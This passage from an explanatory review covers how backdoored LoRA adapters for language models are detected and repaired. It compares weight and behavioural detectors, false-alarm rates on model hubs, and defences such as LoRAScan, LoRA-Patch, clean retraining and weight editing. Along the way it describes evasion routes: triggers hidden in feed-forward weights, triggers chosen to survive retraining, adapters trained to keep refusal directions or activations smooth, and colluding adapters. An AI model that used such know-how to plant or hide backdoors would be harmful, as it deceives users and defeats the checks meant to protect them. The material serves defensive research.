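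The rank-16 threshold also failed at ranks 8 and 32, catching none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagging every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read an adapter's rank from its settings and use a separate threshold for each rank, but would need clean adapters of each rank to set the thresholds. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation failed, but the average norm separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, any given statistic has a one in ten chance of separating the two groups by luck.

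### Looking for one phrase that stands out

The same preprint includes a behavioural detector, which does better when the base model changes. The inspector collects prompt injections that the classifier should catch, puts a test phrase in front of all of them, and records how often the classifier wrongly answers "benign". Repeating this for m phrases gives the rates r₁ to rₘ and two statistics:

mean attack rate = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

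outlier gap = (largest of the rates) − (mean attack rate)

Suppose, as an invented example, that four phrases never fool the classifier and a fifth fools it 50% of the time. The mean attack rate is 10%, and the outlier gap (the highest rate minus the mean) is 40 points. A large gap suggests a narrow trigger that only one phrase sets off, while a high mean suggests a loose trigger that many phrases can set off.

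The researcher used 21 phrases: the real trigger (which cites an RFC), five citations of other RFCs, and 15 phrases with no RFC. Leaving out the real trigger made almost no difference, because the adapters had learned to respond to nearly any RFC. Leaving out all six RFC phrases made a much bigger difference, as the table shows for six adapters.

| Poisoned examples | Gap, all 21 phrases | Mean, all 21 phrases | Gap, no RFC phrases | Mean, no RFC phrases |
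|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 21.3% | 7.0% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 44.3% | 9.0% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 67.7% | 32.3% | 27.7% | 7.3% |

On the same 30 poisoned and four clean adapters, both statistics caught every poisoned adapter when the list included RFC phrases. Without those phrases, the gap caught 25 and the mean caught 26. The missed adapters had all been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the trigger was unreliable. The norm score caught all of these, so combining the two detectors worked perfectly on the small model. On the 7B model, the norm score added nothing.

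Detecting strong backdoors without RFC phrases on the list was partly luck, because those adapters also responded weakly to citations of ISO and other technical authorities, which happened to be on it. The outlier gap failed completely with the preprint's longer trigger, the claimed administrator override. The inspector therefore has to guess something close to the trigger, and no list covers every word an attacker might choose.

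The thresholds from the 1.5B model carried over to other base models. They flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on Qwen 7B and all three on Llama 3.2 1B, and passed the one clean adapter tested on each. This is encouraging, but two clean adapters provide very little evidence about the rate of false alarms.

This detector resembles the 600-prompt scan and was more successful, but its task was easier. A classifier gives one of two answers, and the inspector already knows which one is wrong. With an adapter that writes free text, the inspector would first have to decide what to count. A toxicity classifier could count insults across many test phrases, and a refusal check could count how often the model complies with harmful requests. Slanted answers and misleading advice would be harder to count. The preprint did not test any of these uses.

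### Why the later tests look so much better

In 2023, Dong and colleagues compared their poisoned adapters with clean ones that other people had trained in many different ways. Most later studies compare clean and poisoned adapters that share a base model, a task and a training procedure. This is good practice because it isolates the effect of the poison, but it also removes most of the variation that made the singular-value plot fail. A user who downloads a stranger's adapter can't remove that variation. The same kind of variation caused the rank-16 threshold to flag every clean rank-32 adapter.

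A detector trained on a more varied set of adapters can work across different recipes, provided they resemble something in its training set. *Z-PEFT*, from August 2026, uses 16 singular-value statistics for each attention head, one of the parallel units into which a transformer divides its attention. A single logistic regression trained on 23 combinations of task, attack, rank and adapter type reached an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters of the same kinds. In a separate test that left out one rank at a time, the AUC never fell below 0.96.

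A detector can still rank adapters backwards when they are of a type it wasn't trained on. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. When PEFTGuard was trained only on ordinary LoRA, its AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.000, so it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. The *Z-PEFT* detector scored 0.26 in a similar test.

Attacks unfamiliar to the detector are a harder problem, because an attacker can invent a new one. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis et al.) trained three detectors on three of the news attacks and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the AUCs.

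| Attack left out of training | Per-head statistics | PEFTGuard | February detector, five-number version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Rare word | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Sentence structure | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Biblical style | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The February detector averages 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The full detector might do better, because the version in this test condenses each adapter to five numbers instead of 20, and PADBench supplies only query and value weights. PEFTGuard had a 24-hour training limit, which may have worsened its results.

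The per-head detector had an AUC of only 0.635 on toxic adapters with a single-word trigger when they were missing from its training set, even though it had trained on the other toxic set. When these adapters were represented in training, its AUC was 1.000. A near-perfect score on toxic adapters therefore doesn't mean that a detector can identify toxicity in the weights, because it may only detect the particular attack it was trained on.

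### Backdoors in weights the detector doesn't read

PEFTGuard, the February detector and the per-head detector were all tested only on attention weights. This is a serious gap because a trigger can sit entirely in the feed-forward modules. LoRATK's feed-forward-only merging leaves the useful adapter's attention weights unchanged, so a detector that reads only those weights must give the poisoned file the same score as the clean original.

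The May norm score does include feed-forward modules, where poisoning increased the average norm of the corrections by about 2% to 3%, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for attention. But the adapters in that study came straight from training on poisoned data, as did those in the February study and PADBench, according to their makers. The 600-prompt scan did cover merging, using FUSION on Vicuna, but none of the later results measures how well a detector finds a poisoned adapter that someone has merged into a useful one.

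Merging could make detection harder if the useful adapter's weights hide the backdoor's contribution, or easier if the sum of the two adapters has an unusually high norm or rank. If only the feed-forward weights were merged, a hub could also check whether a new file contains the same attention weights as an adapter it already hosts. A match would mean that somebody had reused the adapter, which is often legitimate, but the hub would then know exactly which weights to examine.

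Filters that reject adapters with suspicious configurations take little compute, but attackers can evade them. *Colluding LoRA* reported in March 2026 that adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together, so checking each file separately can miss them.

### A 1% false alarm rate on a large hub

A detector that wrongly flags one clean adapter in a hundred sounds accurate. Whether it is useful depends on how rare poisoned adapters are. If a fraction p of all adapters are poisoned, and the detector catches a fraction s of those and wrongly flags a fraction f of the clean ones, the share of flagged adapters that are really poisoned is

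ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hub hosts 50,000 adapters, and a detector catches every poisoned one but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Nobody knows how many poisoned adapters a real hub contains, so the table uses three hypothetical counts.

| Poisoned adapters on the hub | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 1% |
| 50 | 50 | 500 | 9% |
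| 500 | 500 | 495 | 50% |

With 50 poisoned adapters, ten out of eleven flags would be false. The detector already catches every poisoned adapter, so the hub needs to reduce false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would get 50 false alarms alongside the 50 real cases, and half of the flags would be correct.

Demonstrating such a low rate takes many clean adapters. By the 3/n rule, a detector that raises no false alarms must be tested on about 300 clean adapters to support a claimed rate of at most 1%, and on about 3,000 for 0.1%. The February study tested 50 per model family. The clean adapters should also vary in rank, task and training mistakes as much as the ones people upload, because testing on a thousand adapters from one recipe mostly measures the false alarm rate for that recipe.

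A second test can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose the hub runs a behavioural detector on the 550 flagged adapters, and this detector also has a 1% false alarm rate but catches only 25 of every 30 poisoned adapters. About 42 of the 50 poisoned adapters and 5 of the 500 clean ones would remain flagged, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If unusual but clean adapters tend to set off both detectors, more than five clean adapters will remain flagged.

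The harm from a false alarm also depends on who is checking. A hub that removed every flagged file would penalize about 500 honest people, so it would need someone to review the flagged files first. A user choosing between several similar adapters can drop a flagged one and lose almost nothing. A weak detector may still be worth running for them, as long as they don't treat a pass as proof that the adapter is safe.

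## Blocking or removing the trigger in an adapter already in use

The surest way to remove a trigger is to unload the adapter. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, set one of the two small matrices to zero throughout their poisoned adapters, which has the same effect as unloading them, and the attack success rate fell to 0%. But the user also loses the adapter's skill, and may not want to give it up just because the adapter was flagged by a detector that often flags clean files. Researchers have therefore tried to disable the trigger and keep the skill by training the adapter further on clean data, rejecting triggered prompts, steering the model while it runs, and editing the adapter's weights.

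### Further training on clean data

Dong and colleagues tested re-alignment, their term for further training on clean conversations, on three of their most effective poisoned adapters. They trained for up to 3,750 steps, twice the default length of the original training. The keyword matching rate stayed high, and the FUSION adapter was the most resistant.

The rank-one toy layer shows why training on clean data can fail to remove the trigger. Prompts that leave the third input (the trigger direction) at 0 don't change the trigger's weight, however long training lasts.

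Training on a clean prompt that overlaps slightly with the trigger weakens the link, but slowly. The update is proportional to the third input times the probability of the attacker's word. With an overlap of 0.1, that probability is 17%, which gives 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017. A prompt with the full trigger and a normal answer would give 1 × 0.88, over 50 times as much, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately write such examples and has to hope that their clean data overlap with it.

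*LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a study of image models, reports a similar pattern. A trigger spread across the whole picture overlaps with features also found in clean pictures, and a short round of training on clean pictures suppresses it. For a trigger confined to a small patch, the researchers instead reconstruct the trigger and train the adapter to correctly classify pictures containing it.

Tests of clean training on language models have had mixed results. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, used LoRA to make Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write a fixed encryption key into its code in response to one particular request. Clean training removed the key completely. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, and Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, compared their own defences with clean training.

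| Test | Clean data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, link in the answer | conversations | high | high |
| Lin and colleagues, encryption key | coding problems | whole key | no part of the key |
| Obidov and colleagues, insult | not stated | 100% | 1% |
| Obidov and colleagues, refusal | not stated | 100% | 7% |
| Obidov and colleagues, harmful compliance | not stated | 87% | 29% |
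| Huo and colleagues, harmful compliance on Llama-3-8B | 300 maths problems | 77% | 78% |

Overlap between the clean data and the triggered prompts could explain two of these results. The Gemini trigger was a coding request worded much like the clean ones, though Lin and colleagues consider it unlike their clean data. Maths problems have almost nothing in common with a triggered harmful request. But overlap doesn't explain why the trigger survived in 2023, when the clean conversations were the same kind of text as the triggered prompts.

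The 29% for harmful compliance is also less encouraging than it looks. Before clean training, Llama-3-8B complied with only 3% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Afterwards, it complied with 52%, with or without the trigger. The trigger no longer made a difference because the model had lost about half of its refusals, so users could get harmful answers without knowing the trigger.

Attackers can also design a trigger to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack that chooses the trigger so that training on the ordinary task pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the backdoor. Clean training might then preserve the trigger. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which a trigger for insecure code survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest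 and harmless answers.

### LoRAScan: rejecting single prompts

LoRAScan leaves the adapter unchanged and checks each prompt before the model answers. It monitors the r numbers that the adapter computes between its two small matrices. Obidov and colleagues found that, at about 5% of the places where an adapter is inserted, these numbers stay steady on clean prompts but spike at a few tokens when the trigger is present.

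For each place, the method measures the size of the r numbers at every token of the prompt. If M is the largest size and a is the average, the spike score is

s = M × log(1 + M/a)

The score is high when the largest value is big and the others are small, as these invented four-token prompts show.

| Size at each token | M | a | Spike score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.47 |
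| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 5 | 2 | 6.26 |

Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and keeps the 5% of corrected matrices where the score varies least, or about ten in an adapter that corrects 196. For each new prompt, the method takes the score at each of these matrices, subtracts the usual score there, divides by the usual spread and averages the results. It rejects the prompt if this average is far above those of the 40 clean prompts.

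LoRAScan caught 98% of triggered prompts when it monitored only the steadiest places, compared with 81% when it monitored every place and 55% when it monitored a random 5% of them.

The tests covered 75 poisoned adapters, one for each combination of model, trigger type and target behavior. The five chat models were two Llamas, DeepSeek, OpenChat and Vicuna, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The five trigger types and three target behaviors (insults, refusals and compliance with harmful requests) came from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. The tests used 12,475 triggered prompts and the same number of clean ones.

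| Target output | Triggered prompts rejected | Clean prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 98.1% | 4.8% |
| Refusal | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| Harmful compliance | 97.4% | 1.0% |
| All prompts | 98.5% | 3.4% |

The detection rate is high for all three targets, which makes sense because the method doesn't use the model's answer. In principle, it should work just as well on a trigger that makes the model produce an advert or a political smear.

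The method rejects 3.4% of clean prompts, but its threshold would reject only about 0.1% if clean scores followed a normal distribution. One likely reason is that the defender picks the steadiest places using only 40 prompts, and some of those places will have looked steady by luck. A random 5% of places gave fewer false alarms (1.5%), which fits this explanation. At a 3.4% rate, someone who sends 20 ordinary prompts has about a 50% chance of at least one rejection. They can reword the request and try again, so each false alarm is a minor inconvenience.

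All 75 adapters were poisoned, so the tests don't show how often LoRAScan would reject prompts on a clean adapter, which is what most users have. The triggers were all short words and phrases. A topic or writing style used as a trigger might spread its effect over many tokens and never produce a sharp spike. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to keep its activations smooth, but they didn't test this, or a trigger adapter merged into a useful one.

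Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds on a server with two A100 graphics cards. A home computer would be slower, but the check needs only one pass over the prompt. The user needs software that can read the adapter's internal values, and the adapter must still be separate from the base model. If the model runs on an online service, the service can run the check but its customers can't.

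### LoRA-Patch: steering towards refusal

LoRA-Patch changes the model's internal state while it writes. It relies on the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. At each layer,

r = (average state on harmful prompts) − (average state on harmless prompts)

Huo and colleagues compute this direction for the trusted base model, r₀, and again with the suspect adapter loaded, r₁. The shift between them is

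1 − (r₀ · r₁) / (|r₀| |r₁|)

which is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For r₀ = (2, 0) and r₁ = (3, 4), the fraction is 6/10 and the shift is 0.4.

The correction uses two vectors of length 1. The first, b, points along r₀. The second, o, points along the part of r₁ that is perpendicular to r₀. In the example, b = (1, 0) and o = (0, 1). At each of the last eight layers, the patch replaces the state h with

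h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here the patch would add (1.1, 0.6). If r₁ were (4, 3), the shift would be only 0.2, but the patch would still add (1.1, 0.6). Because the correction doesn't depend on the size of the shift, a badly distorted adapter and a nearly clean one get an equally strong push towards refusal. The patch applies that push to every prompt, with or without the trigger.

The main tests used adapters trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 5% of the data poisoned. Huo and colleagues repeated them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Each figure in the table is an average over the five trigger types.

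| Base model and task | Success before | Success after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, commonsense | 73.5% | 42.0% | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense | 75.4% | 60.4% | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B, commonsense | 78.6% | 71.1% | 80.2 | 79.9 |

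The patch lowers maths accuracy by an average of about two points at most, although one Llama-3 adapter lost eight. It is a partial remedy at best, because the trigger still worked 71% of the time on Mistral's commonsense adapters, and someone who uses the trigger as a password can rephrase a refused request and try again. Using general instructions instead of maths problems as the harmless prompts lowered the trigger's average success rate on Llama-3-8B from 39% to 23% with no loss of accuracy.

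An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it. When Huo and colleagues trained poisoned adapters to keep their refusal directions close to the base model's, the patch lowered the attack's success rate only from 79% to 62%.

LoRA-Patch was tested only against backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests, so there is no direct evidence that it helps against insults or adverts. The patch pushes the model towards refusal, which might stop some insults if the model treats abuse as something to avoid. But an advert in an answer about building a PC gives the model nothing to refuse. Training an adapter to insert adverts is also unlikely to change how the model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the model's refusal direction may not shift noticeably. If the backdoor is designed to produce refusals, the patch could make the problem worse.

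The evidence that the shift identifies poisoned adapters is also weak. For each base model, Huo and colleagues compared five poisoned adapters with a single clean one. On both Llama models, the clean adapter's refusal direction stayed closest to the base model's. If poisoning had no effect, that would happen by chance about once in 36 times, so the difference may well be real. But the clean adapter was trained only on maths, while the poisoned ones were also trained on harmful requests, which could have moved their refusal directions even without a trigger. A single clean adapter also shows little about how much clean adapters vary. In the 2026 fine-tuning survey, training on ten harmless questions and answers removed most of a Qwen model's refusals, so some clean adapters probably shift a lot too.

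This matters less for the repair, since the patch can be applied without first deciding whether the adapter is poisoned. The patch changed accuracy by less than two points when applied to one clean maths adapter per model. But Huo and colleagues didn't report how often the patched models refused legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, where a constant push towards refusal would probably do the most harm.

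### Editing the adapter's weights

Fu and Gao tested a permanent repair. They added a polite phrase such as "thank you" to a few clean prompts, found the main direction in which the phrase moved each correction's output, and deleted that direction from the weights. On a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, this cut the success rate of three triggers from 94% to 0%, although they had used none of those triggers to find the directions.

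A polite phrase works because it mostly reveals the adapter's strongest direction, which the trigger relied on in these adapters. In a clean adapter, the strongest direction carries the learned skill. When Fu and Gao applied the same edit to a clean adapter that had learned to write short answers, its average answer grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. The edit also failed on the model Spark-X2.6-4B, where the exact trigger still worked every time.

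Even a successful edit leaves traces of the backdoor. One training pass over five poisoned examples brought the attack's success rate back to 100%. The clean base model stayed at 0% after the same pass but reached 100% after a second, so the edited adapter needed only one pass fewer. This is a risk mainly for someone who later trains the model on data that an attacker can influence.

(One result in the same paper is easy to misread. Fu and Gao report that LoRA-Patch cuts success to 0% before this retraining, but the version they tested edits the adapter's weights. It doesn't show how well the original steering method works.)

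Compressing the weights to fewer bits, as many home users do to save memory, does not disable the trigger either. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, the insult trigger still worked 100% of the time on all five compressed models.

### Options for someone running a model at home

Output filters, sandboxes and signed provenance don't block or remove the trigger. With signed provenance, a publisher attaches a digital signature and a record of how they made the adapter. The table compares these measures with the other options.

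| Measure | What it needs | What it stops | Cost at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading the adapter | nothing | every trigger in the adapter | the adapter's skill |
| Training a new adapter from the base model | examples from a known source | every trigger in the old adapter | collecting examples, some computing time |
| LoRAScan | 40 clean prompts, access to internal values | most short triggers, whatever the output | about 3% of ordinary prompts rejected |
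| LoRA-Patch | trusted base model, harmful and harmless prompts | some harmful compliance | about 15 seconds and 23 GB of graphics memory to prepare |
| Output filter | a description of bad output | recognisable insults, links or commands | a check on every answer |
| Sandbox | a list of what the agent may access | damage from commands | setup time, less convenience |
| Signed provenance | a publisher worth trusting | altered or impersonated files | very little, if publishers sign |

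An output filter can work even if the trigger is unknown, as long as it can detect the harmful text. Fu and Gao's filter caught 144 of 145 malicious outputs with no false alarms. It looks for patterns such as a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, so it can't assess persuasive text. A toxicity classifier could filter out insults, but a polite smear or a recommendation for the wrong drug would probably pass both.

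A sandbox works even when the filter misses a command, because the command can reach only what the user has allowed. Lin and colleagues also advise treating all model output as untrusted. Neither precaution helps someone who only chats with a fictional character, because the harm comes from the text itself.

A signature proves who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would have exposed the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026, but an attacker can sign a poisoned adapter under their own name. Even then, the signature helps a hub trace and withdraw everything from the same publisher after an attack. Dong and colleagues also suggest proof-of-learning, a training record that lets others check how the publisher produced the weights. However, honest training on a poisoned dataset would pass this check.

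Training a new adapter from the base model, not from the suspect adapter, avoids the old trigger. Fu and Gao needed 69 seconds to train on 100 clean examples and about nine minutes for 1,000, using a 500-million-parameter model. A larger model would take longer. Given the results of the 2026 recycling study, someone with 100 good examples often has little reason to repair a suspect adapter.

A hobbyist without examples is in a harder position. They can keep the adapter away from tools and private files, filter its answers for toxicity, and unload it if it produces something strange. These steps take little effort and protect against most insults and dangerous commands, but the hobbyist would still have to notice slanted or misleading answers themselves.
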